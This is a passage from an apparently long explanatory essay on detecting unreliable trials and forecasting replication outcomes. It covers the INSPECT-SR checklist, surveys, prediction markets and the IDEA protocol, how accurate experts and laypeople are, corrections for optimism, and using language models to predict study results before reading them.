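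The reviewers agreed more on factual matters than on questions that required interpretation. Inconsistencies were so common that the team had a senior expert reassess many of the trials. Plausibility is therefore hard to assess with a checklist, because two people can answer the same question differently.

Only 57 of the 206 trials passed with no concerns. The team excluded 59 and left 79 awaiting more information, while another 11 turned out not to be randomised. The most common reason for exclusion was that the researchers had registered the trial late or not at all. This breaks an important rule, but honest researchers can do it, so exclusion alone doesn't imply fraud. When the team repeated the reviews' analyses with only the trials that had passed, the results were often less precise, but the estimated effect rarely changed direction.

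Wilkinson and colleagues warn against testing INSPECT-SR by comparing its verdicts with retractions, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. They are right, but without that comparison the checklist has no measure of accuracy. One could instead apply it to manuscripts and then have other people inspect the spreadsheets without knowing the checklist's verdicts. The trials at *Anaesthesia* suggest that many fabricated studies would pass the checklist when it is applied to the manuscript alone.

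### The cost of a wrong accusation

In 1986 Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher, questioned the data behind an immunology paper by Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and others. US government investigators later examined the ink and paper of Imanishi-Kari's notebooks and looked for statistical patterns in her handwritten counts. In 1994 they found her guilty on 19 charges of misconduct. She appealed, and her lawyers could challenge the evidence and question witnesses at the hearings. The appeals panel dismissed every charge in 1996.

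The investigators had far more information than a paper's reader has, and their case still failed once the accused had a chance to respond. Someone who finds an oddity should therefore describe it precisely, ask the authors about it, and leave the question of intent to a body that can hear both sides. Wilkinson and colleagues follow this principle in INSPECT-SR, stating that concerns about a trial are not an accusation of misconduct. Reviewers can exclude a trial without deciding whether anyone lied, though its authors may still suffer if colleagues take "serious concerns" to mean fraud.

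Suspicion can also fall unfairly on whole countries. Among trials with spreadsheets, Carlisle judged seven of ten from Egypt to be zombies, but only one of 22 from South Korea. He asks whether his method magnified his own bias. An assessor who expects more false data from one country may search its spreadsheets harder, find more, and then expect still more next time. Journals could reduce this risk by asking all authors for data and by hiding names and countries from the person who checks it. Asking all authors is feasible, since *Anaesthesia* had a policy of requesting data for every trial it sent to reviewers during the nine months that Bramley studied.

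Excessive caution also does harm. Carlisle describes many fruitless hours spent trying to contact ethics committees and regulators abroad. In one case, the journal had waited more than a year for an institution to finish investigating a trial the journal had already published. Confidentiality rules protect authors who may be innocent, but they also prevent editors from warning other journals about a rejected manuscript. Of the trials in which Carlisle found false data, 24 later appeared in print, including 15 he had judged to be zombies.

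Authors often do not answer questions about their trials, but this is poor evidence of guilt because people change jobs and lose files. Weibel and colleagues gave authors two weeks to respond and another week after a reminder, and received 35 responses to 165 queries. If a question remained open, they marked the trial as "awaiting classification", which kept it out of the analysis without declaring it false.

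## Combining the forecasts of many experts

Two assessors who use the same checklist on the same trial often disagree. If their mistakes differ, averaging their judgments should be more accurate than relying on one of them. Since 2012, researchers have tested this by asking dozens or hundreds of people to forecast replication results before they came out.

Suppose three people give a claim probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and it replicates. Their squared gaps are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average forecast is 0.5, and its squared gap is only 0.25. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts, and the same relation always holds:

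squared gap of the average forecast = average squared gap − variance of the forecasts

So by this measure the average forecast is never worse than the individual forecasts are on average, and it improves on them most when they disagree. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all three people are too optimistic by 0.1, their average is also too optimistic by 0.1.

### Averaged surveys

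In a survey, each person privately states the probability that each claim will replicate, and the organiser averages the answers. The averages tend to bunch in the middle, because a few doubters lower the forecast for even a very solid claim.

In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) tried several alternatives on surveys about 103 claims. The best was a simple vote, which counts each answer as a yes or a no and uses the share of yeses as the forecast. It reduced the average gap between forecast and outcome from 0.42 to 0.39. That isn't strong evidence for voting, because scoring by the plain gap rather than the squared gap rewards exaggerated confidence.

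Dreber and colleagues asked psychologists how well they knew each topic, but giving more weight to those who claimed more expertise did not improve the forecasts. The plain average was right on 58% of outcomes and the weighted average on 50%. People outside the field can also predict outcomes fairly well. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology were right 59% of the time on 27 findings, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) compared groups of experts and novices on claims from COVID-19 preprints and concluded that judging some findings may not require expertise.

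### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. With only a few dozen traders, a buyer might wait days for a seller. The organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade at a price set by a formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If s is the number of "replicates" contracts the program has sold, minus those it has bought back, then

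price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

The constant b is the liquidity, and a higher b means that each trade moves the price less. Because the price rises continuously during a purchase, the cost of the purchase is the increase in

C(s) = b × ln(1 + e^(s/b))

In a market with a liquidity of 100 that has not yet sold any contracts, the price is $0.50. A trader who buys 50 contracts pays 100 × [ln(1 + e^0.5) − ln 2], or about $28.10, which is $0.56 per contract. The price rises to e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or about $0.62. The trader receives $50 if the claim replicates, a profit of $21.90, and loses the $28.10 if it doesn't.

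A trader who thinks the claim has a 62% chance of replicating should stop buying when the price reaches $0.62, because the next contract would cost more than it is worth. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% should keep buying until the price reaches $0.70. People who think the price is too high can push it down by buying "does not replicate" contracts, which cost $1 minus the price.

The formula is called a scoring rule because it pays people for improving the forecast. If the claim replicates, a trader who moved the price from p to q earns b × ln(q/p), which here is 100 × ln(0.62/0.50), or about $21.90 using the unrounded price. A trader who moved the price the wrong way loses money. The organisers fund the payouts, but with a starting price of $0.50 they can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $69, on each claim.

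Dreber and colleagues used a liquidity of 100 and gave each trader $100. Spending $10 on one claim could move its price from $0.50 to about $0.55, and spending all $100 could move it to $0.82. So no single trader, however well informed, could make a claim look nearly certain. This is one reason to treat a price as only an approximate probability.

In the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled, markets stayed open for up to two weeks and averaged 76 trades per claim. About 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour and 90% within a week. Later trades moved prices up and down without consistently improving them, so a one-week market would probably be enough.

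Some teams have added artificial traders to prediction markets or replaced the human traders with them. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti (2026) found that markets with both human and artificial traders mostly matched or beat those with only artificial traders.

### The IDEA protocol

Traders see one another's bets but not necessarily the reasons behind them. The IDEA protocol makes the reasons part of the procedure. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, used it for SCORE, and Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS*, describe the steps:

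1. Each member of a small group, usually four to seven people, reads the claim and the paper. They privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability that the claim will replicate.
2. The members see everyone's estimates and reasons and discuss them, usually with a facilitator.
3. Each member privately makes a second estimate.
4. A formula combines the second estimates.

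The discussion lets someone who has noticed a flaw tell the others, and can reveal that two people have understood the claim differently. Because the second estimate is private, nobody has to agree with the most senior or most stubborn member. Asking for bounds is supposed to make people consider arguments against their first impression, although Fraser and colleagues acknowledge evidence that this may not work.

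The formula for combining forecasts can be a plain average, or it can give more weight to people who offer a wider range of reasons or are more willing to change their minds. A statistical model can also take into account the study's sample size and effect size. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset of 4,000 claims includes results from 38 formulas. With so many formulas and few known outcomes, the best performer will look good partly by luck, so researchers should choose the formula before they see the outcomes.

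In an early trial, five groups of five people assessed 25 claims, and their combined forecasts were right on 84% of them, with an AUC of 0.94. Accuracy is likely to be lower on unfamiliar claims. The claims in the trial came from earlier replication projects with published results, and Fraser and colleagues expected that some participants already knew the results. Most participants were also psychologists judging psychology papers.

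### How accurate the forecasts have been

The psychologists in the markets run by Dreber and colleagues also completed a survey before trading. If a price above $0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right on 29 of 41 outcomes (71%), compared with 23 of 40 (58%) for the survey average. The markets' accuracy was close to the 69% expected if their prices are read as probabilities. At a price of $0.60, for example, a prediction of success should be wrong 40% of the time.

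Gordon and colleagues combined 40 of these claims with 63 from three later projects in psychology, economics and general social science. The markets were right on 73% of the 103 claims and the surveys on 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The average price was $0.63, but only 49% of the claims replicated. Prices and survey averages had almost the same correlation with the outcomes (0.58 and 0.56), and their correlation with each other was 0.85. The traders had already answered the survey, and trading apparently added little information beyond their answers.

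The average gap between forecast and outcome was clearly smaller for the markets (0.38) than for the surveys (0.42). But market prices were more extreme than survey averages, and more extreme forecasts score better on this measure. Later studies found smaller differences in Brier scores.

One of these is *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, by Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026). They chose findings from classic articles on social psychology and decision making, half of which had more than 1,000 citations. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, and survey averages at 0.26. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the markets and 0.24 for the surveys, which is not a reliable difference.

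Both methods were right on 18 of the 28 claims (64%), only two more than someone who always predicted success. The market correlation was 0.08 for the 12 claims in the 2019 round and 0.56 for the 16 in the 2020 round. With so few claims, both figures are compatible with the 0.58 in the pooled data.

SCORE collected by far the most forecasts. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two teams that each assessed 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used markets and surveys with rewards for accuracy, and repliCATS used IDEA groups. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS.

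These medians are fairer than the 76% and 78% in the Center for Open Science announcement, which come from the best-performing metric for each method. But the medians are based on only 37 replications, so the 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from about 57% to 85%, and the five-point difference between the teams amounts to about two claims. The New York Times (2026) reported that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time across a larger set of 132 replications.

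*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports a less favourable figure, a median correlation of 0.23 between SCORE's forecasts and replication outcomes. That median covers human forecasts and automated ones, which were not consistently accurate, so it probably understates how well people can predict replication.

Overall, groups of people can tell stronger claims from weaker ones, and they judge roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of claims correctly. No study has shown that markets, surveys or IDEA groups are clearly better than the other two methods.

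### Choosing a procedure

Since surveys and markets are similarly accurate, the choice depends mostly on cost and on what else the organiser needs. A survey is the sensible default for a long list of claims because it is cheap and people can answer whenever they like. But in the studies that compared the two, the survey always came just before a market. Chandrashekar and colleagues warn that this may have improved the answers, so a survey on its own could do worse.

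A market makes sense when dozens of people are willing to trade, the organiser can pay them, and someone will run the replications needed to settle the bets. It is also useful if news may arrive while the forecasts are open, because traders can respond immediately. Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many claims and then replicating a random few, so that traders have a reason to take every claim seriously.

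The IDEA protocol suits claims that nobody can replicate, such as those about a past election, and decisions that need written reasons. An editor can do more with "the control group had a different task" than with a price of $0.35. The groups can be small, but each person's assessment took just under half an hour on average. A group of five would therefore spend about 2.5 hours on each claim, or about 7,500 hours on 3,000 claims.

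### Markets that choose what to replicate

Forecasts are especially useful if they help researchers decide which replications to pay for. In a decision market, the final prices determine which claims the organisers will test. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, ran such a market on 41 online experiments from one leading journal. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade with, and announced in advance that they would replicate the 12 claims with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17.

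Choosing some claims at random gives people a reason to bet according to their beliefs on every claim. If claims with mid-range prices were never tested, nobody could make money by trading on them, and people would bet only on claims they expected to finish near the top or bottom. But with two random picks from 17, each claim has only a 2/17 chance of selection. The organisers therefore raise the payout on a randomly chosen claim from $1 to $8.50 per contract, which keeps the contract's expected value the same.

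Of the 12 highest-priced claims, 10 replicated (83%), compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced (33%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 52% to 98% and from 10% to 65%. The comparison also leaves out most of the claims that traders found hardest to predict, so it overstates how well they would sort a typical set of claims. Across all 26 replications, the correlation with outcomes was 0.51 for prices and 0.48 for the survey average.

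The result also depends on what counts as success. Holzmeister and colleagues also tried counting a replication as failed if its effect differed significantly from the original one. By that criterion, six of the 12 highest-priced claims failed, but only three of the 12 lowest-priced. Small original studies pass this test easily because their estimates are imprecise. Traders were betting on statistical significance, so this doesn't show they forecast badly, but a high price doesn't guarantee that the published effect size is right.

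In the Center for Open Science's *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* (2024), Holzmeister called the study a "proof of concept". Replicating the claims with the highest and lowest prices is a good way to check whether traders know anything, but it may not be the best use of a replication budget, because people usually learn more from a replication when its outcome is uncertain. A funder might prefer to replicate claims priced near $0.50, or those that would matter most if they were wrong.

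### Would a simpler rule do as well?

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack doubts that prediction markets are worth the trouble. In Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, he points out that only 25% of social psychology findings replicated in one large project, so someone who always bet on failure would have been right 75% of the time. He also reanalysed the 103 pooled claims using only the original p-values, predicting success if p was below 0.005 and failure otherwise.

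| Method | Predicted failures that failed | Predicted successes that replicated | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | 28 of 31 (90%) | 47 of 72 (65%) | 73% |
| Survey averages | 20 of 22 (91%) | 48 of 81 (59%) | 66% |
| p-value rule | 39 of 54 (72%) | 35 of 49 (71%) | 72% |
| Always predict failure | 53 of 103 (51%) | none predicted | 51% |

Always betting on failure would have done badly because about half of these claims replicated. Among the 54 social psychology claims, it would have been right on 36 (67%), while the markets were right on 41 (76%). Among the other 49 claims, always betting on success would have been right on 32 (65%), while the markets were right on 34 (69%).

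Someone who knew only which field to bet against would therefore have been right on 68 of the 103 claims, the same number as the survey average, which is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures. But that person would have needed to know the replication rates in advance, and could not have said which social psychology findings to trust. A constant forecast also has an AUC of 0.5, well below the 0.76 in SCORE.

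The p-value rule is a stronger alternative to the markets, since it was right on 74 claims and they were right on 75. Theory also supports a cutoff near 0.005. If a study has 50% power, its test statistic is as likely to fall below 1.96, the threshold for significance, as above it. Among significant results from such studies, the median statistic is 2.63, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0084. A finding with a lower p-value probably came from a study with more than 50% power, so a repeat would be more likely than not to succeed. Vu and Faridani, who used exact p-values, also matched the markets' accuracy. Anyone can apply such a rule to thousands of papers at almost no cost.

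Still, the traders knew something that the p-values did not show. When Schimmack put the market forecasts and the p-values into one statistical model, each improved the prediction. Among claims with the same market forecast, the odds of replicating were about four times as high when the p-value was below 0.005. Traders could look up the p-values, so they may have given them too little weight. It would be sensible to start with a forecast based on the p-value and ask people to adjust it.

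The two methods also make different mistakes. A low market price is strong evidence that a claim won't replicate, since 90% of claims with low prices failed, but a high price is only weak evidence that a claim will replicate. Schimmack would prefer the reverse, because the most useful forecast would identify findings that don't need another study. But identifying likely failures is more useful to someone deciding which papers to check first.

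He also argues that a single study is often the wrong thing to forecast. One claim in the pooled data was that people rate their lives as a whole differently if they are first asked about their marriage. Traders gave this claim a 72% chance of replicating, but it did not replicate, and a published meta-analysis had already found a much smaller effect than the original study reported. Forecasters should see a summary of any earlier studies of the same question before they answer.

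### Why forecasters are too optimistic

In all of these projects, the average price was higher than the share of claims that replicated. The size of the gap seems to depend on how the replicators chose their sample sizes.

| Claims | Effect the replications could reliably detect | Average price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in psychology | The published effect | $0.56 | 38% |
| 18 in economics | The published effect | $0.75 | 61% |
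| 28 classic findings | The published effect | $0.70 | 57% |
| 26 online experiments | Two-thirds of it | $0.59 | 54% |
| 21 from *Nature* and *Science* | Half of it | $0.63 | 62% |

Forecasters usually learn the power of each replication, but in the first three projects this was the power to detect an effect as large as the published one, which is often exaggerated. If the true effect is half that size, a replication with a stated power of 90% has only a 37% chance of success. A forecaster who believes the effect is real and treats 90% as the chance of success will be far too confident. The gap almost disappeared when the replicators planned for effects half as large as those published.

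This can't be the whole explanation. Many Labs 2, which tested psychology findings in many laboratories at once, had very large samples, yet its prices still averaged $0.64 for 24 claims, of which 46% replicated. It counted a replication as successful only if the p-value was below 0.0001, which may explain some of the difference. Forecasters may also trust published findings too much.

The simplest correction is to subtract the average error from every forecast. The Brier score equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, so this lowers the score by the square of the average error. For the 103 pooled claims, the average price was about 0.14 too high, so the correction would lower the score by 0.14², or about 0.02. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a similar bias of 0.13, and correcting it would have improved their market's score from 0.22 to about 0.20. That would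 widen the market's lead over a constant forecast of 0.5 from 0.03 to nearly 0.05, but it wouldn't change the AUC.

The data from Dreber and colleagues suggest that subtracting a fixed amount from the market price is about right. In their markets, the chance of replication rose almost one for one with the price but was about 17 percentage points lower, so a price of $0.70 meant a chance of about 53%. The size of that gap is very uncertain because the data include only 41 outcomes.

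These gains also depend on the organiser knowing the bias in advance. Subtracting 0.14 from the prices for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, where forecasters were almost unbiased, would have worsened the Brier score by about 0.015. It would be safer to tell forecasters how likely each replication is to succeed if the true effect is only half the published size, and then correct any remaining bias once some results are in.

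## What experts look at, and which of them are accurate

A probability alone doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. If forecasters can explain their reasoning, a beginner could learn it from a page of instructions, which could also be given to an AI model. Otherwise, a learner would need many worked examples.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, studied the reasons people wrote down during the early trial of the IDEA protocol. In that trial, the combined forecasts of 25 people were right on 84% of claims. With only 25 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%.

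Most of the participants were graduate students or early-career researchers in psychology who were in Rotterdam for a conference on improving the field. Eighteen had experience with pre-registration, publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. The participants probably knew more about replication than most psychologists. The claims were also easier than usual to forecast, because the organisers chose only those with high-powered replications, in which true effects are less likely to fail by chance.

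### The reasons people wrote down

The participants wrote 1,893 short notes to explain their forecasts. Three analysts independently sorted the notes into 24 categories, such as effect size, sample size, plausibility and reputation. They compared their decisions, waited at least two weeks and sorted all the notes again. The main analysis used only the categories on which the analysts agreed well enough.

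Notes are categorized by what someone mentioned, regardless of what they concluded from it. For example, the "effect size" category includes a note from a participant who trusted a claim because of "how strong the effect is". It also includes one from a participant who called an effect "HUGE" and unrealistic, since students would surely have noticed if one way of studying were so much better than another.

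The more accurate participants more often mentioned effect size (p = 0.017) and the reputation of the field, journal, authors or their institution (p = 0.028). One of them wrote, for example, that the literature on priming, which tests whether subtle cues change behaviour, is "particularly suspect". More accurate participants were also more likely to draw on private knowledge, such as how a research group works, and to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

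These four results are tentative. About one of the 24 categories would reach the 5% level by chance, and none of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for 24 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.002. Wintle and colleagues planned this analysis only after sorting the notes, and they describe it as exploratory.

Mentions of plausibility, sample size and p-values had little or no relation to forecasters' accuracy, but these features could still be useful cues. If nearly everyone considers sample size, mentioning it can't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, however well sample size predicts replication. The analysis shows how the better forecasters differed from the others, not which features of a study to look at.

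Participants who mentioned more kinds of reasons were also somewhat more accurate. The number of categories they used explained about 17% of the variation in their Brier scores before discussion (p = 0.04) and 15% afterwards (p = 0.06). Perhaps considering more aspects of a study improves a forecast, in which case a checklist would help beginners. But forecasters who are already careful or skilled may also write more, and then a checklist would do little. Some accurate forecasters wrote hardly anything, so the notes don't record everything they considered.

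### What discussion adds

The evidence on discussion is firmer, because Wintle and colleagues registered their prediction that it would help. Participants' Brier scores fell by an average of 0.03 after discussion (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), and 20 of the 25 improved. Of the 625 individual forecasts, 254 got better, 121 got worse and 250 did not change.

Some of this gain could occur even if nobody learned anything. Suppose the forecasts for a claim have a standard deviation of 0.2, or a variance of 0.04. If everyone moves halfway towards the group's average, the variance falls to 0.01, so the average squared gap falls by 0.03 whether or not the claim replicates. The trial had no comparison group that saw the other forecasts without discussing them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from discussion.

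The notes do suggest that people learned something. One participant cut a forecast from 70% to 50% after realising that the sample size did not match the reported degrees of freedom. Another went from 75% to 40% after hearing about contrary evidence and learning that the authors had run several tests on an existing dataset. Facts like these are easy to put into words, and the groups shared them in discussions of about 15 minutes. People who rated their own expertise lowest improved the most.

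### Does experience help?

People's ratings of their own expertise are a poor guide to their accuracy. When Dreber and colleagues weighted their survey by these ratings, it was right about three fewer of the 40 outcomes. The weighting may not have hurt accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped. In the Rotterdam trial, people who rated themselves as more expert overall were also no more accurate.

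*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) compared 88 beginners with 98 more experienced participants. The beginners were undergraduates at a US university, and most of the experienced participants were doctoral students or early-career researchers. The experienced group scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and replication, compared with 6.6 for the beginners. Both groups used the IDEA protocol, and 29 of the claims they assessed had high-powered replications.

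After discussion, individual beginners were right on 69% of claims and experienced participants on 61%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). But the average gap between forecast and outcome was almost the same, at 0.42 for beginners and 0.43 for experienced participants. Among the 24 claims whose replications met a stricter requirement for statistical power, the difference in the share of correct forecasts was no longer significant.

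The beginners may have done well simply because they were more optimistic. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 66% of the time. Beginners' forecasts averaged 69%, compared with 65% for experienced participants, and higher forecasts are more often on the correct side of 50% when most claims replicate. Neither group's forecasts correlated reliably with the outcomes (the correlations were 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants).

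Both samples did equally poorly, on claims that hardly anyone could have known much about, such as one from a preprint about humour in Italy during lockdown. Experienced groups did better than beginners on the 16 replications that collected new data (72% compared with 63%), but the difference amounts to one or two claims.

The COVID-19 study also casts doubt on two findings from Rotterdam. People with experience of pre-registration were more accurate there, and after discussion, so were people who did well on the quiz's statistics questions. The COVID-19 study had about seven times as many participants, and neither characteristic was reliably related to their accuracy. Its claims were harder, which could hide a real relation, but neither is a dependable basis for choosing forecasters.

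People with no research training can also predict better than chance whether a study will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, participants who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw the Bayes factor for the original result and an explanation of it (for example, that 4.6 "qualifies as moderate evidence") were right 67% of the time.

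The first group had to rely mainly on how plausible the finding sounded. The researchers concluded that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. This fits the low priors that Dreber and colleagues inferred for leading psychology journals. Almost anyone can use counterintuitiveness as a cue.

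### Cancer researchers and oncologists

Biomedical experts have done worse. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) collected forecasts from 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about the first six experiments that a large replication project planned to repeat. All six measured the effect of a treatment or a gene on tumours in mice.

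On average, the researchers gave a probability of about 75% that a replication would find a significant result in the original direction, and 73% of their forecasts were above 50%. Five of the replications had results by the time of publication, and none succeeded. The Brier score for these forecasts was 0.55, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The researchers gave an average probability of only about 50% that the new effect would be at least as large as the original.

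Forecasters did slightly worse on the experiments closest to their own work (a Brier score of 0.61) than on the others (0.52). The team had found them by searching for researchers who had cited each original paper or published similar work. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that specialists may focus on an experiment's details and neglect how often similar experiments fail.

Researchers with a higher h-index did better. (A person with an h-index of 25 has published 25 papers with at least 25 citations each.) On the three experiments that both samples assessed, experts also predicted statistical significance better than trainees, with an average Brier score of 0.43 compared with 0.51. But every replication failed, so the more pessimistic person always got the better score, even if they distrusted all cancer research equally. The study is good evidence that researchers were too optimistic, but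 it can't show whether anyone could tell a strong experiment from a weak one.

The replications may also have been hard to carry out. The project eventually planned to repeat 193 experiments, and Wintle and colleagues note that none of the original papers gave enough detail to design a replication without asking the authors. Critics considered two of the early replications uninterpretable. A forecaster could have been right about the biology but wrong about whether another laboratory would get the experiment to work.

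In a 2021 study in *The Oncologist*, some of the same researchers asked 137 oncologists whether each of five ongoing trials in their specialty would achieve its main goal. On average they gave the trials a 34% chance, and 40% succeeded, so the oncologists were not too optimistic overall. But they could hardly tell which trials would succeed. Their AUC was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5, and their average Brier score was 0.29.

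The oncologists may have done poorly partly because doctors are supposed to randomise patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better, so the easy cases never reach a trial. The oncologists also had no result to examine, whereas someone forecasting a replication can look at the original p-value and sample size. Their poor performance therefore doesn't mean that clinicians are bad at judging published trials. Nobody seems to have tested that skill on a comparable scale.

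### Finding good forecasters by their record

A much larger set of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict their results in advance. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Most of the forecasts concern the size of an effect in a new study, not whether an old study will replicate.

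DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference. People who forecast well in one study tended to do so in others, so DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of "superforecasters".

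They recommend giving more weight to forecasters with good records and shrinking the combined forecast towards a more realistic value. Suppose forecasters expect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, and past effects have averaged half of what people forecast. A researcher planning a study should then assume an effect of about 0.15, and will need four times as many participants as an effect of 0.30 would require.

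Confident forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform were less accurate, and the platform calls high confidence a "warning sign". The cancer researchers showed the same pattern, although most of them were confident of success and every replication failed. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports similar results for a different kind of judgment. Across 384 expert ratings, neither the experts' confidence nor their familiarity with the subject was reliably related to whether they were right.

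The Rotterdam trial seems to contradict this, because forecasts with narrower bounds were more accurate there. But the upper bound on a forecast of 95% can't exceed 100%, so extreme forecasts tend to have narrow bounds for purely mathematical reasons. People whose bounds were narrower on average were no more accurate than others, so bounds may help to rank one person's forecasts by likely accuracy, but they don't help to choose between forecasters.

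Field expertise sometimes helps. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends in society month by month. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. But teams with expertise in the topic were more accurate, as were those that used simpler models and based their forecasts on earlier data. Specialists may do better when they can learn from a long series of past outcomes, which most researchers lack for replications.

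### Unspoken skill or simple cues

One explanation is that forecasters use a few easily learned cues, such as a surprising claim, a weak p-value or a field with a poor record. The strongest evidence comes from the COVID-19 claims, which a separate team also assessed using a survey and a prediction market. The organisers set each starting price using only the original p-value, and participants then traded.

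| Forecast for the 29 claims | Right |
|---|---|
| Starting price, from the p-value alone | 76% |
| Survey average | 72% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Beginners' groups, after discussion | 66% |
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% |
| Always predict success | 66% |

Trading lowered the accuracy of the prices from 76% to 69%, a difference of only two claims. A rule based on p-values was also about as accurate as the markets on the 103 claims that Gordon and colleagues pooled.

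In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) compared the forecasts of 640 behavioural scientists in five studies with those of linear models and crude rules, such as assuming that interventions never work or that all published psychology is false. The scientists were consistently no better than these alternatives and often worse.

A crude rule can beat experts just by being less optimistic. Suppose four interventions have true effects of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and an expert forecasts 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The expert has ranked them perfectly but is off by 0.2 every time. Someone who always forecasts zero is off by only 0.075 on average but can't tell which intervention works best. Bowen's result is therefore a good reason to correct for experts' optimism but a weak reason to ignore their rankings, and it is compatible with DellaVigna and Vivalt's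 finding that average forecasts are informative.

The notes about effect size are the first reason to think that experts use an unspoken skill. A large effect can be a reason to trust a claim or to doubt it, depending on the subject, the design and how many people took part. Beginners given a list that includes "consider the effect size" would still have to know how large an effect of that kind should be, which is the difficult part. Schimmack's reanalysis of the pooled claims also suggests that traders used more than the p-value.

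Experienced assessors also seem to share knowledge that beginners lack. Across all 100 COVID-19 claims, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.68 with the final market prices, compared with 0.35 for the beginners' forecasts. But experts can share mistaken beliefs too, and on the claims with known outcomes they were not noticeably more accurate than the beginners.

For social science, simple cues probably account for most of the accuracy that researchers have measured. Otherwise, beginners and laypeople would do much worse than they do, and a rule based on one number would not be about as accurate as a prediction market. Experts do seem to add a little accuracy, and much of it may come from specific knowledge that they could write down if asked. For example, the people who exposed the canvassing study and the materials paper could say exactly what bothered them.

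Replication forecasts may also understate what experts can do, because accuracy depends more on a general sense of which results are solid than on the ability to find a particular flaw. Predicting whether a typical psychology claim will replicate seldom requires a specialist to notice that a laboratory could not have run the experiment it reported.

To test directly whether the skill can be taught in words, researchers could give beginners a written list of cues, with typical effect sizes for each field, and see whether they then judge claims that nobody has yet replicated as accurately as experts do. Münster Center for Open Science's *Guess the Replication*, an online game from 2026, could supply part of the answer. Players see a study's title and abstract, and for some studies the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. They then guess whether the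 study replicated. Comparing guesses with and without the impact factor would show whether that cue helps or misleads people. A fuller version could add the p-value, the sample size and the field's typical effect size one at a time.

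## Asking a language model to predict the result

Most readers see a paper's result before they have thought about what to expect. A language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, makes it practical to predict the result first for thousands of papers. An analyst gives the model a study's design but not its findings, and asks it to predict the effect with an interval around the prediction. The analyst then measures how far the reported result is from the prediction.

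### Measuring the surprise

Suppose a trial tests whether text-message reminders raise pupils' exam marks. A model given only the trial's design forecasts an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with an 80% interval from −0.035 to 0.135. The paper reports an effect of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.08.

The interval extends 0.085 either side of the forecast. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the forecast's own standard error is 0.085/1.28 = 0.066. The gap between forecast and result reflects this uncertainty and the chance error in the study, which combine as

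√(0.066² + 0.08²) = 0.104

The result is 0.55 above the forecast, and 0.55/0.104 is about 5.3 combined standard errors.

This calculation assumes that both errors follow a bell curve and are independent. It also assumes that the model's interval is for the true effect and leaves out the study's chance error. If the interval already included that error, adding 0.08 would count it twice. (An 80% interval that included it would have to extend at least 0.10 either side, so this one would be too narrow.)

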